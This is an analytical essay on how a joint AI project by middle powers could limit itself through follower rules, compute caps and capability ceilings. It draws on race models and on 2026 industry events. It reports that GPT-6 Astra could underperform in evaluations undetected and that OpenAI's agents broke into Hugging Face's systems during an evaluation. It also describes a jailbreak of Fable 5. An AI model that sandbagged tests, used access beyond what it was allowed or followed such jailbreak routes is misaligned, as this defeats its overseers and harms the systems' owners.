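A joint project might well be stronger in some fields than in others, since its members could pool data that American companies lack. If they pooled biological data, for example, the project might trail by a year overall and still lead in protein design. To prevent this, the members would have to apply the rule separately to each sensitive field k, so that Pₖ(t) ≤ Fₖ(t − L). This would require more tests and more arguments about what counts as a field, but without it the project could lead in the areas that worry other states most.

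### The part of the frontier that nobody outside can see

So far F(t) has stood for the public frontier, the best models that outsiders can use or test. Leading developers also have models they haven't released. METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and reported a higher figure on the company's version of the Epoch index than Anthropic had published. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment, the figures differed mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

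If a leader has a capability for h months before outsiders can test it, a project with a lag of L months is L + h months behind. The members would be giving up more than they had promised, which rival states might welcome. But h can change without outsiders noticing. If the leaders stopped releasing models but kept building them, the public record would show no new advances, and the project would seem to catch up while falling further behind.

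Members could not solve this by tying the rule to the true frontier, because they would not know where it was. Any government that wanted to go further could also excuse breaking the rule by claiming that the Americans must already have something better.

The project would also have to decide whether models with restricted access count as part of the frontier. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is available to every paying subscriber, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. If the rule counts only models that anyone can use, leading developers could hold the project back in cybersecurity by restricting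 access to their best systems. If it also counts restricted models, the project would need those developers' cooperation to find out how capable the models are.

### The race as a formal model

The main argument for a follower rule is that a project that stays behind won't push the leaders to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to test this argument, using a model in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

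- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost a team part of its advantage.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

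The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk. The equilibrium is s = μ/(en), where the two effects balance, or full safety if that number is above 1. Each extra team lowers that number, because every team is then less likely to win anyway and so has less to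 lose by taking risks.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take bigger risks. With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities as well as its own. The next table shows the results of the formulas for a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
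| Nothing | 0% | 33% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in every row. With private information, however, a third team can lower the risk when skill matters more. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams take risks in that version and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

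The third team in these calculations is a full contender, with the same chance of leading as the others. A middle-power project with enough money would also be a full contender if it aimed for the frontier. If other states believed it would never try to lead, it would not add to n. On these figures, that belief could avoid an added 11 to 33 percentage points of disaster risk. The exact numbers mean little outside the model, but they show why it matters whether the leaders trust the promise.

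### A close follower and a distant one

In the version with public information, the strongest team always wins in equilibrium, but how careful it can be depends on its lead. If it leads the second team by Δ in capability and chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will hold back only if this is at least s − Δ, which requires s to be no higher than Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

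Take a leader with a capability of 1.5, a rival at 1.2 and enmity of 0.5, and add a joint project at various distances.

| Teams in the race | Lead over the second team | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and rival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| With a distant project at 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| With a close project at 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| With a project at 1.4, ahead of the rival | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
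| Leader and distant project, no rival | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Leader and close project, no rival | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

As long as the rival is in second place, the project makes no difference, however far behind it is. It does harm only by passing the rival, which a follower rule would forbid. But if the rival dropped out, for instance because Washington and Beijing agreed to stop competing, the project would become the second team. The leader could then be completely safe if the project were far behind, but would still be under pressure to cut corners if it were close. A short lag therefore matters most when the great powers are cooperating, as in the example of a pause.

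The situation in 2026 was closer to the first four rows. On 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra appeared, the leaders on Epoch's index were two American companies 0.8 points apart, Anthropic with 162.5 and OpenAI with 161.7. A project at its six-month limit of 156.2 would have joined Moonshot (157.3), Google (157.1), Alibaba (156.4) and xAI (156.2), all several points behind the leaders. Index points are not the units of the model, but it is hard to see how one more developer in that group would have worried the leaders more than the four already in it.

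The pressure on the leader also depends on enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues assume is equal between all teams. If it varied, the same reasoning would apply to each challenger separately, and the one with the smallest ratio of distance to enmity would put the most pressure on the leader. American allies might not take great risks to beat an American company, so their project could put less pressure on the company than a hostile rival further back, even if the allies were close behind.

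### When a laggard becomes dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead is always safer when everyone knows everyone's capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It models a race between two states over many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up after every round. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so states have a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

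A state that is behind faces a hard choice. It can wait and probably lose, or it can deploy a technology that it barely understands. The choice depends mainly on the product of enmity and what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, which is roughly how well the less advanced technology works. Under certain conditions on the technology's risks and the speed of progress, they prove three results:

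- If the product is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe, and there is no risk of disaster.
- If it is in a middle range, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk.

A laggard's gamble can also make the leader deploy earlier, since by winning quickly it prevents the other side from causing a disaster.

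For a joint project by American allies, the first two cases seem most likely. Stafford and his co-authors say that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to match an American weapon, while Russia might. If enmity is low, a promise to stay behind helps, because the race is no more dangerous when the project is behind than when it is level. But alliances can change, and a coalition that had lost access to American models and feared permanent dependence might resemble the desperate laggard. A rule that kept it behind would make it more tempted to gamble.

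Versions of the model with three states are closer to the middle powers' situation. One leader and two laggards are safest when enmity and low-tech performance are both fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either, and a follower rule would produce roughly that arrangement if the United States and China stayed level. The result comes from numerical examples, so it shows that a third state can make the race safer by staying behind, but not that it usually would.

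In the model, a follower would not always calm the race by giving away its safety research, and publishing every small advance could sometimes do harm. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back when deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If researchers bring that risk below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster goes up. The overall risk falls again only if researchers make further improvements. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety findings until those findings substantially reduce the danger.

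### Would the leaders treat a follower as a contender?

On one reading, a follower is not in the race. Leicht notes that even companies near the frontier don't seem to see a business case for being second-best, and that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. If the leading model takes most of the profit and strategic advantage, a project a year behind can't compete for either, and the leaders can ignore it.

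The leaders would have to know that the project was behind. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) points to earlier research in which a state that overestimates a rival invests too much in capability and increases the danger. The United States built its atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. States that learn they are far behind may concede, which lowers the risk. A project could keep the leaders from overestimating it by regularly publishing its capabilities. Yet in *Racing to the Precipice* ignorance is safest, so publishing would help only if it showed that the project was well behind. Evidence that the project was only slightly behind might alarm the leaders more than silence would.

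On the other reading, a close follower still puts pressure on the leader, even if it never intends to overtake. With a three-month lag, a company would have only three months to sell each new model before the project was allowed to offer an equally capable one, perhaps at cost. The company might respond by releasing models sooner and testing them less. It would also have to consider that the project could drop its promise and reach the frontier with one successful training run.

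A follower can also speed up others. If it published its models openly, as Macron wants his coalition to do, developers further behind could copy its methods. Stafford and colleagues warn that more openness might turn incapable laggards into capable ones, "potentially increasing risk dramatically". A project twelve months behind the frontier would add less than one three months behind, because much of the frontier's knowledge would already have leaked out after a year. The readings differ mainly over how far behind the follower would be. A lag of a few weeks would hardly reassure anyone, but the evidence from the models and from Epoch's index suggests that a year would leave the leaders with little reason to react, as long as they believed the lag would last.

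### What the race models leave out

In both models, the race ends when one team wins, and the others get nothing further from the technology. AI has so far been different, because a country that adopts a good model a year late can still use it in its hospitals and factories. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum contest, but that applying the same picture to countries is misleading, and actively harmful for middle powers. If that is right, the project's members have less reason to be in the race, and less reason to gamble than the laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

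The models also leave out changes in the speed of the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* the states learn at a fixed rate and pay nothing for research, so the model can't show whether a follower makes the leaders spend more and advance faster. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes a team can improve its position only by lowering safety. But a worried leader might buy more chips instead, which would bring dangerous systems sooner even if no team cut its precautions.

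Safety may also help a developer to win. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion in which Armstrong took part, one participant argued that teams' systems must be safe in some respects to work in the real world. The discussion also raised the idea of a government regulator, which the model doesn't include. If customers avoid unreliable AI systems, or regulators forbid them, a follower close behind would do less damage than the formulas imply.

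The two models also leave out bargaining between teams. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself because each side gains by keeping it, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is the right size. A follower rule is a weaker version of the laggard's half of this deal. If middle powers adopted one without asking for anything, they would give up a concession for which Washington might have offered something in return.

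Finally, neither model lets a team promise to stay behind; a team either competes or has no reason to. Stafford and his co-authors leave aside races that end when the laggard gives up, but they expect corner-cutting to be worst near the point where a race stops being competitive. A project whose members were openly debating whether to stay behind would be near that point.

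## How a capability ceiling would work

Members who preferred a ceiling to a follower rule would have to decide in advance how much capability is too much, and a badly chosen figure would stay in force until they changed it. Their rule would have to settle five things:

1. What to limit. It could be the computation that goes into a model, particular dangerous skills, or a whole kind of system.
2. How to measure it, and who runs the tests.
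3. How far below the danger level to stop.
4. When to test. If the project waits until training ends, it may already own the model it promised not to build.
5. What to do after a breach.

The size of the safety margin depends on the tests. Call the danger level D and the stopping level K. Between two tests during training, a model may gain some amount r. A test may also underestimate the model by an error e. After training, engineers may find ways to get more out of the same model, for instance by giving it better tools, and this adds a further amount u. To stay safe, the members need

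K ≤ D − (r + e + u)

If D were 100 on some scale and the three amounts were 2, 3 and 4 points, the project would have to stop at 91. Testing twice as often would halve r from 2 points to 1 and let the project go to 92. The error e is the hardest to bound. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to.

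After a breach, the project would have to stop the training run, but the weights (the model's trained parameters) would still be on its machines. Deleting everything produced since the model last passed a test would reassure rivals most, but it would also destroy an expensive asset and evidence that safety researchers might want. The members could instead encrypt the weights and split the key, so that no government could decrypt them alone. But a locked model keeps its value, and in a crisis some members would want to unlock it. The members should choose between deletion and locking before training starts, because afterwards they would know exactly what they were giving up.

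### A compute cap

A compute cap is the easiest ceiling to apply. Engineers know roughly how many calculations a training run will take, so they can reject one that is too large before it begins, whereas they can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute partly for this reason, and rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot account for every risk. As a commercial precedent, Microsoft once accepted a compute cap in a contract with OpenAI.

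Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that thresholds in recent treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Most of these thresholds mark where regulation begins, and developers could exceed them under supervision. One proposal, by Tolga Bilge, comes close to a joint project that limits its own training. An international laboratory would do all training above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

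The EU AI Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It classes general-purpose models trained with more than that as posing "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers, but it does not cap the size of the models they may train.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². They argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Their limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 but forbidden GPT-4, an older and weaker model that took about 2 × 10²⁵.

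This happens because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the researchers measure the effect with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

A model's capability can be written as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k shows how much extra compute helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k, based on three families of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168, and b grew by an estimated 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. An earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, was about 3.

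| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute that a 10²⁵ run would match after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (bottom of the December 2025 range) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× (December 2025 estimate) | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 50× (top of the December 2025 range) | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²¹ |

The range is too wide for members to set a schedule years ahead for tightening the limit. Much of the uncertainty comes from Llama 3.1, which gives a gain of about 20 times a year, while the two older model families give 4 and 5 times. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to exclude it.

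A project would keep advancing even if its compute were frozen. By the same central estimates, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. A project that kept up with new algorithms would therefore advance at a little over half the frontier's pace.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting algorithm research as well as training. A joint project could restrict its own researchers, but it could still use what others publish. It could also cap the compute available for experiments, though a moderate cap might not slow research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could have made under various caps, and finds that even doubling a cap would make relatively little difference.

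Developers can also gain capability from compute that the cap doesn't count:

- With distillation, the project trains on the answers of a stronger model. Its own run may be small because another developer has already paid for the large one. The estimate of 6 times a year leaves out distilled models, so it doesn't cover this route.
- The project could use its own models to write training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a future in which this takes most of the compute, and the training that follows takes only a small fraction.
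- Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, falls outside a cap that counts only the first stage. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether to include it. Scher and colleagues would give it a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.
- A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on each one. A cap on training does not limit running time at all.

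The members could close most of these gaps by counting every calculation that helps to produce the weights, including those used to generate data. They could also ban distillation from any model that exceeds the cap. The computation used to run the model is harder to limit. They could restrict how many chips the project owns, but a project that serves hospitals and ministries in ten countries needs a lot of chips, and it could use all of them on one difficult problem.

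Lowering the cap every year would make violations harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the less compute a violation needs, the smaller the facility needed to hide it. A compute cap is probably best used as an early check that stops very large runs, alongside a limit on what the resulting models can do.

### Thresholds for dangerous skills

The leading companies have already defined capability levels that call for special precautions, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

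| Threshold | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | Safeguards needed before deployment | First model treated as High in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Safeguards needed during development as well | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Relates to making known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5 treated as having reached it |
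| Anthropic, CB-2 | Relates to making novel weapons of these kinds | Not reached by Claude Opus 5 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replacing its researchers, or speeding up progress dramatically | Not reached by Claude Opus 5 |

None of these thresholds is a capability ceiling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company continue development past its Critical threshold if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A joint project could use the same definitions but require training to stop when a model reaches a threshold.

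GPT-6 Astra is an example of how such a rule might work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on the answers, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On the new test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also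 gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

A test can't measure how far a model's abilities extend beyond a perfect score, so a joint project would need tests that remain difficult well above its ceiling. It would also need a rule for cases where testers are unsure whether a model has crossed the ceiling. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It confirmed them on 1 September. If a joint project had set its ceiling at Critical and required confirmation before acting, its members would have held a forbidden model for at least 25 days. If the rule had required them to stop when in doubt, they would have had to stop on 7 August, even though later tests might have cleared the model.

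OpenAI chose something in between and paused certain training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during another evaluation. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Astra went on sale on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

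Scholefield and colleagues describe a related disagreement over who must prove whether a model is dangerous. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough for policymakers to act on, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. Their approach seems to suit a joint project better, because the ceiling is there partly to reassure outsiders. The members would have to accept that they would sometimes halt a harmless model.

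A safety margin would have helped in Astra's case. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and reached Critical, the danger level, about seven months later. A project that stopped at High would have stayed about seven months of progress below that level.

### Whether developers can leave the dangerous skills out

The members would give up little under a threshold on hacking if they could keep improving their models in medicine, law and engineering without also making them better at hacking. The developers' own statements suggest that this is only partly possible.

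Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. It comes close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger cyber model, at finding software flaws, but is far behind at turning them into attacks. In the model's system card, a technical report, Anthropic writes that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* similarly attributes the skills of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

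The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions this account. It raises the suspicion, without inside evidence, that Anthropic explicitly trained Mythos in cyber skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. If so, a joint project could avoid much of the danger by not doing that training. But if Anthropic's account is right, a ceiling on cyber skill will eventually limit general ability as well.

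The Opus 5 results suggest something between the two. Opus 5 is close in overall intelligence to Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The ability to find flaws may come with programming skill, while the ability to exploit them may depend more on what the developer chooses to teach. But this is a single comparison, made by the company that sells the models. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic went further and "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities in training. That model was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks but also less capable overall, so the comparison does not show whether the efforts worked.

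Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying skill in its weights. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who stole Astra's weights could still try to train the refusals away. A capability ceiling should therefore apply to what a model can do with its safeguards switched off.

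### Limits on the kind of system

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, Will MacAskill suggests restricting fewer models. An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim to build AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Everyone else could still build very large models for other purposes.

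He singles out AI research because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. People would then have little time to respond, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He would also use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation.

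MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the restriction. Under a licensing system, a trusted company could exceed the compute threshold if it accepted oversight and agreed not to work on automating AI research. Alternatively, the law could allow large runs without a license but ban producing a model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. He considers licensing more restrictive and the legal ban riskier. Only a few developers could afford such runs, so inspectors could audit models during training or even work inside the companies.

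Middle powers could adopt this proposal as a rule for their own project, which would build large models but never try to automate AI research. MacAskill names two risks that would also apply to such a project. The list of forbidden capabilities might miss a dangerous one, and third parties might give a permitted model forbidden capabilities with some extra training. The second risk would be much greater if the project published its models' weights.

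A commenter on the proposal raised the further difficulty of drawing a bright line around AI that can "meaningfully autonomously do AI R&D". Much of AI research consists of writing code, analysing results and reading papers, and businesses want models to do all of these. MacAskill's text contains a partial answer, which is that financial fraud is illegal even though the law cannot specify every condition under which it occurs. But courts settle disputed cases of fraud, and a joint project would need some equivalent that other countries trusted.

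A rule about what members "aim" to build would also permit capabilities they did not intend. Opus 5 got better at cybersecurity even though Anthropic did not aim for that. Programming ability might lead to skill in AI research in the same way, so the members would have to test the finished model for research ability.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would build what they call a Scientist AI instead of agents. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and give each answer a probability to show users how uncertain it is. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

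The design would suit a joint project on medicine or climate science. It could also serve as a guardrail for other developers' agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. However, the 2025 paper is a research plan, and it leaves open how much capability a project would lose by giving up agents.

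An AI system that cannot act as an agent could still provide dangerous knowledge. A system that explains biology well enough to help find a vaccine might also explain how to make a virus more infectious, and one that answers questions about machine learning could speed up AI research. Users could also make the system work somewhat like an agent by carrying out its answers one by one. The members would probably have to combine a ban on agents with capability thresholds in biology and AI research, and with control over who could use the system.

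### How a fixed ceiling ages

Suppose the members had set their ceiling at the level of GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. On Epoch's index that is 155.9 points, against GPT-6 Astra's 167. If F is the frontier's level, K the ceiling and g the frontier's yearly growth, a project at its ceiling trails by

lag = (F − K) / g

If the frontier advanced 15 points a year, the lag would have been (167 − 155.9) / 15 = 0.74 years, or about 9 months. A year later, with the frontier at 182, it would be about 21 months. The actual interval between the two models was 7 months because the frontier advanced faster than 15 points a year during that period.

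As long as the frontier keeps advancing steadily, the project's lag grows by a year every year, whatever the growth rate g. At 15 points a year, the gap in capability would grow from 11 points to 26 within 12 months. By Epoch's rough conversion, which may no longer hold, the leaders' models could at the start do tasks about 5 times as long as the project's models could, and nearly 40 times as long a year later.

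The next table compares three rules for a project that starts at 155.9 when the frontier is at 167. In the compute cap's row, the project advances at 54% of the frontier's pace, an assumption based on the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Rule | Lag at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling at 155.9 | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| Compute cap that members never lower | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
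| Follower rule with a nine-month lag | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |

The figures for the compute cap are very uncertain. After two years, a project under the cap could be anywhere from 11 to 29 months behind the frontier, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute.

A new project would also need time to reach its ceiling. If it took two years to build its data centres and train a model at the permitted level, it would arrive 33 months behind the frontier. Members who choose a ceiling because it looks only slightly lower than the current frontier should therefore calculate the lag for the date they expect to reach it.

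### Who may move the ceiling

The members would need to lower a compute cap regularly to keep its effect the same, while they will face pressure to raise a capability ceiling. They could use different procedures for changing the two limits.

Several proposals address how often to revise a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without full approval from the Parliament. A joint project could give a technical body a similar power to lower the compute cap quickly. It could also have the cap fall by a set factor each year unless the members voted to keep it.

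Raising a ceiling should be harder, and the developers should not decide it alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework when its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A rewrite can be defended, since most of the document dates from 2023 and the company was adding stronger monitoring at the same time. But if a joint project revised its ceiling just as it began to restrict the project's work, Washington and Beijing would reasonably question the ceiling's purpose.

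The members could require approval from a large majority of their governments, published test results and a waiting period of several months before raising the ceiling. Requiring unanimity would be stricter, but it would let a single member with a rival project hold the joint one back, which is the danger Brundage identified.

The rule should also specify what would justify raising the ceiling. One possible condition is evidence of safety, which the MAGIC proposal would require before each advance. Similarly, a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

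Another possible condition for raising the ceiling is that other developers have passed it, so keeping it no longer prevents the danger. This would make the project more useful but gradually turn the ceiling into a follower rule. If the members raised the ceiling by 15 points once a year and the frontier also advanced 15 points a year, a project that reached each new ceiling immediately would be about 9 months behind the frontier after each increase and 21 months behind just before the next.

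## What a limited project could still deliver

A project that trails the frontier by nine months, or by 21 once its capability limit is out of date, has to give its members something they could not buy or download for less. Leicht doubts that it would. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the Fable 5 suspension in June 2026, he considers the "fast-follower", a developer that consistently stays some months behind the leaders. France's Mistral and several Chinese companies have tried this, with mixed success.

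### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht imagines two futures. In one, the US government keeps the most capable models for itself and a few favoured buyers, and those models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead. A follower project would be inadequate here, because a country with the second-best model would still be at the owners' mercy. In the other, American companies sell their best models to anyone who pays. A follower project would then be unnecessary, because middle powers could import a better model than it would build and spend the savings on using that model well.

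He also expects followers to fall further behind as AI becomes more important. Followers learn a lot from the leaders' products, by distilling them or by using them and seeing what is possible, but they can't do either with models the leaders keep private. The leaders' private coding agents would widen the gap. If Anthropic's engineers have much better agents than anyone can buy, Anthropic will improve its next model faster than a follower can. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

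Suppose a project starts a year behind the frontier, which is 14 points on Epoch's index at the recent pace. If the frontier kept advancing 14 points a year and the project advanced only 10, the gap would reach 26 points after three years, or about 22 months. A rule requiring the project to stay twelve months behind would then have no effect, because the project would already be further behind than that.

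So far, followers have kept up better than this. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 was about that far behind when it came out. But followers rely partly on distillation, and the leaders are making that harder. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post arguing for state-backed models, reports that Anthropic now demands stricter verification from research organisations and start-ups.

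### The Oxford memo's objections

Abecassis and colleagues raise four objections to relying on open-weight models or trailing the frontier and copying it. Two of them concern models that somebody else owns. Licences can restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does by barring most military applications. Security agencies may also press developers to stop publishing weights as open models become more dangerous. Neither objection applies to a project that trains its own models, and if open releases stopped, the members would have a stronger reason to fund one.

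The economic objections are harder to avoid. Abecassis and colleagues expect the high fixed cost of training to leave a few leaders with most of the market. They cite the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as signs that investors expect a lasting advantage. They also expect the cost of following the leaders to rise. Leaders fund their next models from revenue, while a follower needs continuous subsidies, and an economy that runs on weaker models is less efficient.

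Members could avoid the loss of efficiency by letting their firms choose which models to use. Most firms would presumably keep their American models and use the project's where it suited them. But in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy American AI, Leicht warns that governments tend to protect domestic developers through regulation, tax privileges and procurement. The governments behind a joint project, perhaps ten of them, would have a reason to favor its models, because they would want to show that somebody was using them.

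### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone shows what losing access can look like. The company suspended them after receiving a US government directive on 12 June. The directive required Anthropic to get the Commerce Department's permission before letting any foreign national use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that this applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed on sale.

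The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), citing CNN, reports that Amazon found it.

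*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

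Fable had been on the market for only four days, so few foreign firms can have come to depend on it. The loss of Mythos was more serious. About 150 organisations had been using it to find flaws in computer systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. These organisations worked in fields such as energy, water, health and telecommunications, in countries including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

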